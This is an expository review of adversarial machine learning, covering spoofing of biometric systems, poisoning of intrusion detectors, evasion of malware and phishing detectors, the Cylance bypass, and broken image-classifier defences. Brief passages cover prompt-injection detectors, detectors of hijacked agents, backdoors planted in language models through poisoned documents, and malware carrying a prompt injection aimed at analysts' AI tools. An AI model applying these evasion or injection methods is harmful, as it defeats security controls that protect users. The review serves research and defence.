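Many designers believed that a login system that checks both face and fingerprint is harder to fool than one that checks only one, because an impostor would have to fake both. Biggio, Fumera and Roli tested this with real matching scores from 517 people. The system scores how closely each trait matches the stored one, and accepts the person if the pair of scores is much more likely to come from the real user than from an impostor. The researchers simulated a fake by replacing one of an impostor's two scores with a score that the real user had obtained, which assumes a perfect copy.

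At a threshold that accepted 90% of genuine users, the system accepted one impostor in 1,000. It accepted 10% of impostors who had a perfect copy of the user's face and about 70% of those who had a perfect copy of the user's fingerprint. The system had learned what impostors' scores look like from people who presented their own faces and fingers. A near-perfect fingerprint score would be very rare among those people, so it can outweigh a poor face score.

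The researchers suspected that assuming perfect copies was too pessimistic. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, checked the assumption against real fakes. They modelled a fake's score as a blend:

fake score = α · (genuine score) + (1 − α) · (impostor score)

A perfect copy has α = 1. Gelatin fingerprints averaged 0.23, and the most convincing group of fake fingerprints, made of latex or silicone, averaged 0.40. The most convincing set of face photographs averaged 0.91. Assuming perfect copies was therefore nearly right for some photographs but far too pessimistic for fingerprints, which had looked more dangerous in the simulation. Rules built to withstand perfect copies can also reject more genuine users than necessary.

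The third system, the intrusion detector, learns what normal network packets look like and flags the rest. It describes each packet by how often each of the 256 byte values occurs in it. Because the owner retrains the detector on recent traffic, an attacker can poison the training data by shuffling the bytes of a planned intrusion so that they are harmless and sending the result as ordinary traffic. The shuffled packet has the same byte counts as the real intrusion.

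The designer had to choose a value for γ, which controls how far each training packet's influence reaches. The researchers trained the detector on 20,000 normal packets from one day and tested it on 20,000 from the next day, plus 205 intrusions. Without poisoning, γ = 0.5 did slightly better than γ = 0.01. Once the attacker supplied about 1% of the training packets, γ = 0.5 did worse, and it kept getting worse as that share grew. With γ = 0.01, performance hardly changed until the share passed 30%. The higher setting makes the detector treat a small area around every training packet as normal, including the attacker's, while at the lower setting a few odd packets have little effect among thousands of ordinary ones. The designer should accept the small loss of accuracy unless an attacker has no realistic way to supply 1% of the traffic.

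### When attacks are rare

These three tests measure the share of harmful items that a classifier catches and the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. People who answer a detector's alarms also need to know its precision, the share of alarms that are real. Precision depends on how common attacks are, and Cárdenas and Baras (2006), in *Evaluation of Classifiers*, complained that the usual tests of security classifiers did not account for this. They also criticized the usual test data for coming from fields without attackers. Text classifiers, for example, were often tested on Reuters-21578, a set of news stories that were not written to evade a classifier.

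If p is the share of events that are attacks, D the share of attacks detected and F the false positive rate, then:

precision = p · D / (p · D + (1 − p) · F)

Suppose a company's detector examines a million events a day, of which 100 are attacks. It catches all 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The staff receive 100 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about one alarm in 100 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be 0.01%. If attackers learn to evade the detector half the time, the number of false alarms stays the same and the real ones drop to 50.

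Security researchers call this the base-rate problem. The base rate is the share of events that are attacks. Stefan Axelsson described the problem for intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most machine-learning detectors still had false positive rates of around one in 100, and only rare exceptions reached one in 1,000.

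Spam filters largely avoid the problem because spam is so common; it made up two-thirds of the TREC collection. Intrusion detectors do face it, and Biggio, Fumera and Roli evaluated theirs with a measure that includes false positive rates of up to 10%. If one packet in 10,000 is hostile, a 10% rate produces about 1,000 false alarms for every hostile packet. Their test is a good guide to which γ resists poisoning, but a designer would need another test to learn whether the detector is usable.

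Since nobody knows exactly what share of events are attacks, Cárdenas and Baras proposed plotting the share of attacks detected against the share of alarms that are false, with a separate line for each assumed rate of attack, from one event in 10 to one in 10 million.

Detectors for language models have the same problem. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, which means instructions hidden in a language model's input to make it act against its user. One detector wrongly flagged only 1.3% of ordinary harmless inputs, but its precision was 89% when one input in ten was an attack and 7% when one in 1,000 was. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors that look for signs that an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. Attacks or other anomalies made up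 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. When the researchers assumed that 2% of sessions were attacks, one of their own detectors raised about 12 false alerts for each real one.

Attackers also choose how often to attack, so they control the base rate. Cárdenas and Baras considered a poor detector that catches 75% of attacks and wrongly flags half of everything else. An operator who always trusts its alarms is wrong half the time when there are no attacks, and one who always ignores them is wrong every time when there are only attacks. If the operator instead trusts each alarm with probability 4/5, the error rate is 40% however often the attacker attacks. This calculation treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad, which few security teams would accept, but an operator can repeat it with different weights.

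Cárdenas and Baras call an evaluation secure if no feasible attacker can make the result worse than the figure it gives. To get this figure, the analyst assumes that the attacker's only aim is to make the measured result as bad as possible. The 2004 game gives spammers a more realistic aim, but its filter can do worse than predicted if their actual aim is different. The worst-case figure holds for any aim, as long as the analyst has described the attacker's capabilities correctly.

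### Attacks outside the threat model

The attacker's capabilities are hard to specify because an analyst can easily overlook one. The spam test measures a spammer's effort by the number of words changed. The image spam of 2005 put its text in pictures, which removed every incriminating word in a single step. The test would count that step as dozens of changes, and all eight filters read only words.

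Biggio, Corona and colleagues acknowledge that simulating attacks does not account for unknown or changing aspects of the attacker. They argue that it is still worth doing because attackers then need more time, skill and money to find a new weakness. Each round of the arms race takes longer, and the classifier stays useful for longer with less supervision.

The experiments support part of this argument. A spammer has to change more words to damage the best of the eight filters as much as the others. But none of the three tests measured how long a classifier lasts against real attackers, and choosing the filter carefully doesn't make it harder for a spammer to switch to pictures. It is therefore reasonable to expect the delay for attacks similar to the simulated ones.

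The 2016 study of fake faces and fingerprints simulated many fakes beyond the known ones by varying the average and spread of α across all possible values, and it reported a range of acceptance rates instead of one figure. The acceptance rates for newer fakes, which the study had not used to build its model, could fall within that range. This method helps with fakes made from unfamiliar materials, but not with an attacker who tampers with the stored fingerprints.

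The procedure also depends on the data the designer has collected and gives only general guidance on simulating attacks in a particular field. When it reveals a weakness, the designer still has to find a remedy. One option is to add the simulated attacks to the training data, but this may make the classifier flag more harmless items.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues mention that, in certain abstract models, a defender who keeps learning from the attacks that occur can compete with one who prepares in advance. Such a defender has to notice the attacks and withstand the early ones, which is easier with spam than with intrusions.

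## Malware and phishing detectors facing real criminals

In the tests by Biggio, Fumera and Roli, the designers simulated the attacks themselves. Malware and phishing let designers compare simulated attacks with real ones, because criminals make money by getting harmful files and fake login pages past detectors, and security companies keep records of what they find. A simulated attack can mislead a designer if it works on a list of features but not on an actual file, or if it works on the file but takes more effort than a criminal needs to make.

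### Altering a file that must still work

Before a detector can judge a file, software has to turn the file into a list of features. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the set of real objects the problem space, Z, and the set of feature lists the feature space, X. A feature mapping φ connects them:

φ(z) = x

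Here z might be an Android app, and x a list of ones and zeros showing which permissions, web addresses and other components the app contains. An attacker who knows the detector's weights can easily calculate the best change to x, but building an app that has the new list is hard. An attacker altering a picture can trace the calculation backwards to the pixels that need to change. This is usually impossible with a program, because many programs share the same list and some lists match no working program.

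Pierazzi and colleagues set out four constraints that researchers should specify for any attack in the problem space. First, they should specify which changes the attacker can make. For instance, an attacker can usually add code to a program safely, but removing code may break it. Second, the altered program must still do its harm. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers have to test for this. Third, the result must look genuine to a person who inspects it. Fourth, the changes must survive cleaning that doesn't use machine learning, such as deleting code that never runs. An earlier attack on Android detectors added single lines to the file in which an app declares its permissions, and a simple check for unused permissions could have found them.

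Adding real code to an app can also add features the attacker doesn't want. Suppose a detector adds up feature scores and flags any app with a total above zero, and the attacker wants to add a harmless-looking feature that scores −1.5. The piece of code that contains it also requests a permission that scores +0.4 and mentions a web address that scores −0.1, so adding the piece changes the total by −1.2. If the app already mentions that address, the change is only −1.1. The attacker has to evaluate each piece of code as a whole, whereas a spammer can add one word without changing any other feature.

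### Evasion by trial and error

These constraints make evasion harder, but a program that keeps trying can meet them without any information about the detector's internals. In *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (2016), Xu, Qi and Evans attacked two detectors that identify malicious PDF files by their structure. PDFrate combines the votes of 1,000 decision trees. Hidost, a support vector machine with a curved boundary and 6,087 features, was designed to resist evasion. When its designers tested it with what they considered the strongest conceivable imitation of harmless files, it missed 30 of 5,000 malicious files, up from 28.

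Xu and colleagues' program started from a malicious PDF and made 48 copies with random changes, deleting some parts and inserting or substituting parts of harmless PDFs. It sent each copy to the detector for a score and opened it in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, to check that it still tried to contact the same internet addresses as the original. The program replaced broken copies, kept the ones with the best scores and altered those again, for up to 20 rounds. When a series of changes worked on one file, the program tried it on others.

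The researchers began with 10,980 malicious files and kept the 500 that ran properly in their sandbox and that both detectors caught. For each detector, the program found a working, undetected version of all 500 files. On one desktop computer, it took an average of 16 minutes per file against PDFrate and 5 minutes against Hidost, mostly to run the sandbox.

The features caused both failures. For one file, adding pages from a harmless document lowered PDFrate's score from 0.998 to 0.43, below the threshold of 0.5. The most important change was in the number of fonts. Most malicious PDFs in the training data contained no fonts because their creators had not bothered to include any text. The detector had therefore learned to treat missing fonts as a sign of malice, although criminals can add fonts whenever they need to.

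Earlier studies had assumed that attackers could only add material to a PDF, but that mistaken assumption alone does not explain why Hidost failed. Of the 2,859 undetected files the program produced against Hidost, 761 differed from the originals only by added features. Hidost's designers had tried one kind of imitation by hand, and the program's random search found others. Hidost was still harder than PDFrate to evade by accident. Files that evaded Hidost also evaded PDFrate for 388 of the 500 originals, while files that evaded PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only two.

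The attacker in this experiment received an exact score for every attempt, and the detectors never changed. Xu and colleagues thought hiding the scores might make their search infeasible. The experiment therefore best represents a criminal who has a private copy of the detector, as is normal with antivirus software.

### A hardened detector for Android apps

Pierazzi and colleagues then tested whether a detector built to resist evasion could withstand an attacker who knows everything about it. DREBIN is an Android malware detector that adds up feature scores. Sec-SVM is a hardened version that limits the weight of each feature, so an attacker has to change more of them. The researchers trained both on two-thirds of a collection of about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, about one in ten of them malicious.

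One tool copied working pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones and arranged for the new code never to run, in a way that standard analysis software would have trouble detecting. Bugs in the underlying software stopped it from altering some apps. Every app it altered got past both the ordinary detector and the hardened version, and most alterations took under 100 seconds.

Hardening made the detector catch less malware even without an attack. Of 5,952 malicious test apps, the ordinary detector caught 5,330 and the hardened one 4,108. The attacker had to add more features to evade the hardened detector, but a single piece of code can carry many features. By measures such as size, the finished apps differed little from those that had evaded the ordinary detector. Counting changed features, as the spam tests counted changed words, therefore overstated the protection.

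A more drastic remedy is a monotonic classifier, in which adding features can only make a file look more suspicious. Pierazzi and colleagues note that when other researchers tried this on Windows malware, the detection rate fell by an average of 13% and false positives were high.

### The Cylance bypass

Antivirus companies face the same trade-off in the products they sell. CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product then owned by BlackBerry, used a neural network to decide whether a program was malicious. In July 2019 the Australian firm Skylight Cyber announced a simple way to evade it. Its researchers had examined the product and found that the model was strongly biased towards a popular video game. When they added text from the game's main program to the end of malicious files, the product classified most of those files as harmless. SC Media reported that Cylance's programmers had exempted some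 of the game's files, perhaps to prevent false alarms. If so, their attempt to reduce false positives had caused the product to miss a large class of malicious files.

Estimates of how often the method worked vary. According to Tom's Hardware's *BlackBerry's Cylance AI Antivirus Defeated by Embarrassing Universal Bypass*, it succeeded with all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and with 90% of a larger sample of 384. The CERT Coordination Center, a body at Carnegie Mellon University that tracks software flaws, puts the rate at about 85% in its notice *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), which also reports a figure of 50% from Cylance's internal tests. Cylance objected to the name "universal bypass". Even at 50%, an unskilled criminal could have used the method, because it didn't require rewriting the malware.

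The text at the end of the file never runs, so the program keeps working after the attack. Spammers had used the same idea for more than fifteen years, padding their advertisements with innocent words, and Lowd and Meek had measured how few words they needed. The designers had also departed from Kerckhoffs' principle, whether or not they meant to, because the detector's security depended on keeping its bias toward the game secret. Anyone who bought the product had the whole detector on their own computer and could look for that bias.

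Cylance released a patch three days after Skylight Cyber's announcement. It added checks for tampering, adjusted the model to detect when a few features weighed too heavily, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published text from working and make similar tricks harder to find. It also thought attackers could almost certainly still manipulate the remaining features, and it advised security companies to keep using signatures and hand-written rules alongside machine learning.

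### What phishers did

Researchers discovered the Cylance bypass, so it doesn't show what criminals do. To find out, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) examined a security company's records in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. The title refers to the usual method of attack in research on neural networks. The attacker computes a gradient, which measures how much each small change to an item would lower the detector's score, and makes the changes that lower it most.

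A company's deep learning phishing detector was unsure about roughly 9,000 phishing pages in July 2022 alone, leaving human experts to decide. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small number of the others and found decades-old tricks. They also searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI systems, and found no incident that stemmed from gradient-based attacks. Their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)".

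*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial phishing detector that compares a screenshot of each page with stored pages of well-known brands. If an unfamiliar page closely resembles a brand's page, the detector treats it as phishing. If the resemblance is weak, it lets the page through, and it sends pages in between to human analysts. A page that a criminal had disguised very well would get a low resemblance score, so the analysts would never see it. They therefore see many crude attackers but cannot tell from their queue how many careful ones there are.

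A phishing page that evades a detector must still persuade a person to type in a password. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people pages that had got past the company's detector, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Most of the pages the company supplied were crude, and participants easily recognised those. Some of the better ones fooled most participants, including people who worked with computers. Alterations that confuse a detector can thus leave a phisher with fewer victims, much as misspellings leave a spammer with fewer customers. A company with limited staff can concentrate on the pages that get past the detector and also fool people.

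Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams altered phishing pages to get past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually rate attacks by the number of queries, which favors the winning team's attack, but a criminal who pays for people's time might prefer the third-place team's. Among 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

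A deployed detector may also be only one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam detection had several layers at the time, each mixing machine learning with other methods. The first layers stopped large-scale attacks, including attempts to probe with many queries, and few events reached the deep learning at the end. The system responded with a delay, based on several layers, so an attacker could not easily tell which part had caught a message.

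### The case against robust models

If criminals rarely use elaborate attacks, a company that prepares for them may waste its money. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, made this argument with a simple cost model. A robust model is one that an attacker cannot reliably fool. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy that a robust model gives up, and p the share of items that are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs c_n and a successful attack costs c_a. The average cost per item is then:

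ordinary model: c_n · (1 − p) · (1 − A) + c_a · p

robust model: c_n · (1 − p) · (1 − A + z) + c_a · p · (1 − A + z)

The ordinary model misclassifies every attack, while the robust model misclassifies attacks at the same rate as other inputs. If a mistake on an attack is as harmful as any other mistake, the models perform equally well when z = A · p. At that point, the accuracy the robust model gives up on other inputs equals the ordinary model's accuracy on those inputs times the share of all inputs that are attacks.

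Raff and colleagues describe a model that is 95% accurate on ordinary items, in a setting where 1% of items are attacks. Out of 10,000 items, it makes 495 mistakes on ordinary items and misses all 100 attacks, for a total of 595 errors. A robust model with an overall accuracy of 94.05% makes the same number of errors. A company should therefore reject a robust model that loses more than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. If one item in 1,000 is an attack, the limit is less than a tenth of a point.

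Training costs make the comparison worse for the robust model. Raff and colleagues estimate that training a robust model can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary one. Suppose a robust model gives up half a point of accuracy in the example above and so makes 45 fewer errors per 10,000 items. If each error costs $10, the company must process about 2.2 million items to recover an extra $100,000 in training costs. It pays the extra cost again whenever it retrains, and malware detectors need frequent retraining.

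The formula also assumes that the robust model would stop the attacks included in p. Most of the 9,000 phishing pages were unlike the training data, so a model hardened against small changes to familiar pages might not have handled them any better.

Raff and colleagues recommend cheaper precautions. A company can make repeated probing harder by asking customers to register with a credit card before they use a model. It can also add hand-written rules, retrain regularly so that an attack prepared against the old model stops working, and have people check a random sample of decisions to estimate p. Raff and colleagues regard attackers with full knowledge of a model as mostly a theoretical worry, because an intruder with enough access to copy the model can usually do damage more directly. In one set of realistic tests they cite, attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time,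 compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) extends the argument to network intrusion detectors. Outsiders cannot normally query these systems or obtain their gradients. Attackers also cannot change the features of network traffic freely, because the features depend on one another. The paper concludes that most defences against gradient-based attacks are resource-intensive and achieve little for these detectors.

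Raff and colleagues do make an exception for the Cylance bypass. They consider robust methods one of the few workable remedies there, because antivirus companies sell their detectors to home users and any buyer can take one apart. They make another exception for fraud detectors, because an attacker may move stolen money beyond recovery. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the robust model remains the better choice under the equations above until its accuracy falls to about 86%.

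### Why cheap tricks persist

Criminals may be using simple methods because those still work. Apruzzese and colleagues note that the decades-old methods in their phishing sample can still get past modern detectors, and they expect an attacker to choose the cheapest method that achieves the goal. On this reading, the lack of sophisticated attacks is partly due to weak defences, and a company that blocks the simple methods should expect attackers to turn to the next cheapest.

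The cost model is weakened by treating p, the base rate of attacks, as a fixed number that a company can estimate, because attackers raise p when attacking is worthwhile. Once Skylight Cyber had announced its method, any malware author could have tried to reproduce it, so one month's p would have been a poor guide to the next month's. Ratings of which attacks are realistic can also go out of date. In 2023 Raff and colleagues rated poisoning attacks unrealistic, but two years later Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in language models with 250 poisoned documents.

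An attacker can automate evasion without gradients. Xu and colleagues' program made random changes and kept the ones that helped. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a similar attacker who tries random changes instead of calculating which bytes to change. So evidence that criminals don't compute gradients is weaker evidence that they don't search systematically.

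Both sides can largely agree that a company should deal with cheap attacks first, since those are the ones it is receiving. Apruzzese and colleagues add that a defence is worth having even if it works only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. The two sides disagree over whether to prepare for more expensive attacks before they appear, which depends on how quickly those attacks might become cheaper.

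### Whether AI tools have made tailored evasion cheap

These attacks took more expertise and labor than computing power. Xu and colleagues needed only a desktop computer in 2016, but they had to write the search program, set up a sandbox and modify the software that takes PDFs apart and reassembles them, because it failed on many malicious files. The teams in the phishing contest relied on expertise. AI systems that write and test code could do much of this work for a criminal who lacks the skill. Such a criminal could also pay someone else to do it. Pierazzi and colleagues warned in 2019 of "adversarial-malware as a service", in which one skilled seller alters files for many customers.

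The best field evidence that criminals keep to simple tricks comes from before AI assistants were widely available. The 9,000 phishing pages date from July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still cited Apruzzese and colleagues as saying that nobody has concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. That may well still be true, but a criminal with an AI assistant would have little reason to use gradients.

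More recent data suggest that evasion is becoming more sophisticated, but do not show that AI is the cause. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025), in *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, studied phishing messages that got past every layer of security at five companies and that employees reported over ten months. They describe sophisticated evasion techniques as increasingly common. Like the analysts' queue, this collection is incomplete because it contains only messages that somebody recognised as phishing.

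If tailored evasion does become easy, the share of attacks, p, rises and robust models become easier to justify. In the 95% example, raising p from 1% to 5% lowers the break-even accuracy from 94.05% to 90.25%. The right defence depends on what criminals use the tools for. If they generate a fresh phishing page for every victim, the detector faces more pages unlike its training data, and robustness to small alterations would not help much. The remedies would be faster updates, other layers of defence and user reports. If they automate searches like the one against PDFrate, the company needs features that a criminal cannot change without losing the harmful behaviour. Xu and colleagues recommended such features in 2016 and expected that finding them would require a deeper analysis of what a file does.

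Defenders have also begun to use AI, and at least one malware author has responded. Check Point Research described a malware sample uploaded in June 2025 to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus products. The sample contained a prompt injection aimed at any language model that an analyst might use to examine the file. Its author anticipated that defenders would use these models and tried to attack them just by adding some text. A single sample can't show how common this is.

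## Image classifiers and defences that failed when the attacker adapted

Gradient-based attacks, which criminals seem not to need, come from research on image classifiers. Since 2014, researchers in that field have published hundreds of defended models, usually with experiments in which the defence stopped known attacks. When other researchers designed attacks for specific defences, most of the defences they tested failed.

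### Many tiny changes

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a classifier mislabel it. For pictures, researchers usually require the alteration to be small:

D(x, x') ≤ ε and c(x') ≠ y

Here x is the original picture, x' the altered one, y the right label and c(x') the classifier's answer. D is the distance between the two pictures, and ε is the most it can be. The most common measure of distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, the usual limit is 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, and a change of that size is hard to see.

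*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that even a simple classifier that adds up weighted inputs is vulnerable if it has enough inputs. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, each scaled to between 0 and 1. Suppose every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02, a positive total means "truck", a negative one means "ship", and a photograph of a truck scores 1.5. The attacker lowers each value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises each value that has a negative weight by the same amount. One such change lowers the score by only 0.0006, but 3,072 of them lower it by 1.93, to −0.43, which changes the label to "ship". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.03.

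Unlike a spammer, who changes a few words completely, someone attacking an image classifier can change every pixel slightly. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing pixels by a quarter of their full range raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% but left the digits readable.

A neural network is not linear, so the attacker needs a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the network with weights θ gives less probability to the right label y. The attack is then an optimisation problem:

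maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ in which no value moves by more than ε

The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to move each pixel value. Because this direction can change along the way, a single large step may miss the best attack. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead:

next x = Π [ x + α · sign(gradient of L at x) ]

The step size is α, and Π moves any value that has gone past the limit back to it. Suppose a pixel's original value is 100, the attack may change it by at most 8, and the step size is 2. The attack starts from a random point, say 107. If the gradient points up, the value becomes 109 and Π moves it back to 108. After the other pixels have moved too, the gradient may point down, and the value then becomes 106.

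In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran this attack on individual pictures from 100,000 random starting points. The runs produced many different altered pictures with almost the same loss. The researchers concluded that other gradient-based attacks would probably not do much better, although they could not rule out a rare altered picture with much higher loss that the search had missed.

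### Ten detectors

By 2017 nobody had found a reliable way to make networks label adversarial examples correctly, so several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. Five added no protection against an attacker who knew about them, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures such as handwritten digits.

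Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported, even when the attacker didn't know a detector was there, because the designers had tested them on weak attacks. One detector, which examined a network's inner layers, caught 99% of adversarial examples made with simple methods. Against a stronger standard attack it caught 81%, and it also flagged 28% of ordinary pictures.

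Carlini and Wagner designed an attack for someone who knows about the detector. They combined the detector and the classifier into a single function with "adversarial" as an extra label, then searched for a small change to the image that produced a wrong label other than "adversarial". A digit classifier with such an extra label had caught 98.5% of attacks by someone who didn't know about the label. The new attack succeeded every time, with changes about 10% larger.

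Another detector relied on a statistical difference between natural and altered images of digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the margins, which are blank in the original collection but carry faint marks after standard attacks. The difference therefore depended on that collection and on how existing attacks worked, and an attacker could evade the detector by leaving the margins unchanged.

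The best of the ten detectors switched off random parts of the network, ran the picture through it repeatedly, and flagged pictures whose label varied. Carlini and Wagner's first attack failed because the detector still caught 60% of the altered pictures. A designer who tested only that attack could have reported a success. Carlini and Wagner then worked out that their loss function was badly scaled for this detector. They replaced it with one that pushed many random versions of the network towards the same wrong label at once, and the new attack succeeded 98% of the time. The detector did make the attack harder, since the changes to CIFAR-10 pictures had to be about five times as large, but people still couldn't see them.

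### Gradients that lead nowhere

By then, designers had begun to test new defences against projected gradient descent and similar attacks, and the defences appeared to stop them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by the machine learning conference ICLR. All nine were claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the attacker's gradient is missing, random or useless while adversarial examples still exist. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

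Thermometer encoding is a defence that leaves the attacker without a useful gradient. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that on a ten-level scale 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The value 0.67 has the same code, so a tiny change usually has no effect and the gradient is zero. Its designers also trained the network on attacked pictures and reported 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when they ran the network, but replaced its steps with a smooth ramp when they calculated the gradient. Their attack reduced accuracy to 30%. The same kind of training without the encoding gave about 50%, so the encoding had made the network easier to attack.

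Another defence randomly resized and padded each picture. Its designers' strongest attack left the network 32.8% accurate, and they called an attack that covered more of the random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero by averaging the gradient over samples of those choices. A third defence, PixelDefend, cleaned up each picture with a long calculation that made gradients impractical to compute. Because the cleaned picture closely resembles the original, Athalye's team calculated gradients as if the cleaning did nothing, and accuracy fell from 46% to 9%.

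Designers could have noticed some of these failures themselves. An attacker who sees the whole network can do anything a less informed attacker can, so an attack without access to the network should never do better than one with it. But in the thermometer paper, pictures prepared on a different network cut accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access left it at 80%. Other warning signs are one large step working better than many small ones, random search finding adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses, or a larger limit ε not helping the attacker. Without any limit, an attack should always succeed, since the attacker can replace the whole picture.

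### Adaptive tests that fell short

An adaptive attack is designed or tuned for the defence it faces. By 2020, the designers of nearly every new defence said they had tested it against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose thirteen defences from the leading machine learning conferences to cover a range of ideas, and got past all of them. Most turned out to add no robustness.

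Many designers had tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting it. Some had chosen a loss that didn't track the attack's success, so even the picture with the highest loss could be one that the network still labelled correctly. Others had built complicated attacks to match complicated defences. Tramèr and colleagues used consistently simpler attacks, finding the one or two components that each defence depended on and aiming ordinary gradient descent at those. They needed no new techniques, but no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, and they concluded that nobody can automate this kind of testing.

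One of the thirteen defences kept only the few largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero, so that tiny changes to the input would cause jumps in the output and spoil the gradient. Its designers published it two years after the study of obfuscated gradients.

| Study | Defences tested | Defences broken | New defences whose designers had tested adaptively | Defences with code available |
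|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 | 10 | Almost none | 3 |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 | 7, one of them partly | About a third | 4 |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | 13 | Nearly all | 13, some on request |

Open code made weak defences easier to expose in this period, but neither it nor better testing habits produced stronger ones. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues similarly exposed weak defences for language models.

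### Why designers fool themselves, and the rules that followed

When designers fail to break their own defence, either the defence works or their attack was poor, and they have an incentive to believe the first. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise designers to finish the defence and then try as hard as possible to break it. A designer has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does. Random testing hardly helps, because attackers search for failures directly. If a classifier fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

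Measuring accuracy separately for each attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on pictures 1 to 6 in a set of ten, and another fools it on pictures 5 to 10. Each attack alone leaves 40% accuracy, but an attacker who tries both on every picture reduces it to 0%. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend scoring each picture against the attack that works best on it.

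The 2019 guidelines begin with the threat model. Designers should state it precisely enough for an experiment to disprove their claim, for example "90% accuracy when no pixel value changes by more than 0.031 and the attacker sees the whole network". Critics have to test the claim within the same limits. Someone who fools the classifier with larger changes has learned something useful about it but hasn't refuted the claim.

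The guidelines also apply Kerckhoffs' principle and add that a defence may keep a secret only if an attacker cannot extract it by sending queries. A defence may therefore rely on random numbers drawn afresh for each picture, but not on a fixed random vector added to every output, because an attacker can subtract the expected output and recover the vector. Designers also cannot assume that the attacker is short of computing time. Athalye and colleagues point out that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust.

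Within those limits, designers should build new attacks for the finished defence, investigate why existing attacks fail on it, and repeat this work if they change the defence. Carlini and colleagues see very little value in tests against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Designers should also release the code and the trained network so that others can continue the attack.

### Training against the attack

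Mądry and colleagues put the attacker inside the training process. Ordinary training picks the weights θ that make the average loss small. Theirs solves this problem:

choose θ to minimise the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the designer's response, so this is a zero-sum version of the games that others had built for spam filters. For each batch of training pictures, the computer alters the pictures by running projected gradient descent against the current network, then adjusts the weights to label the altered pictures correctly. With seven attack steps per picture, training needs about eight times as many gradient calculations as usual.

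Training against a weaker attack takes less computation but may not make the network robust. Networks trained against attacks that take a single large step learned to resist only those attacks, and had no resistance to projected gradient descent at the usual limit on how much an image can be changed. The network also has to be large, since some small ones trained on adversarial examples gave every picture the same label.

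On CIFAR-10, the best network was 87.3% accurate on ordinary pictures and 45.8% accurate under a 20-step attack with the usual limit of 8. The same design with ordinary training was 95.2% accurate on ordinary pictures. Mądry and colleagues called their result "still far from satisfactory", but their defence was one of the two whose accuracy under attack Athalye and colleagues could not reduce below what the designers had claimed. The other was a variant of the same method.

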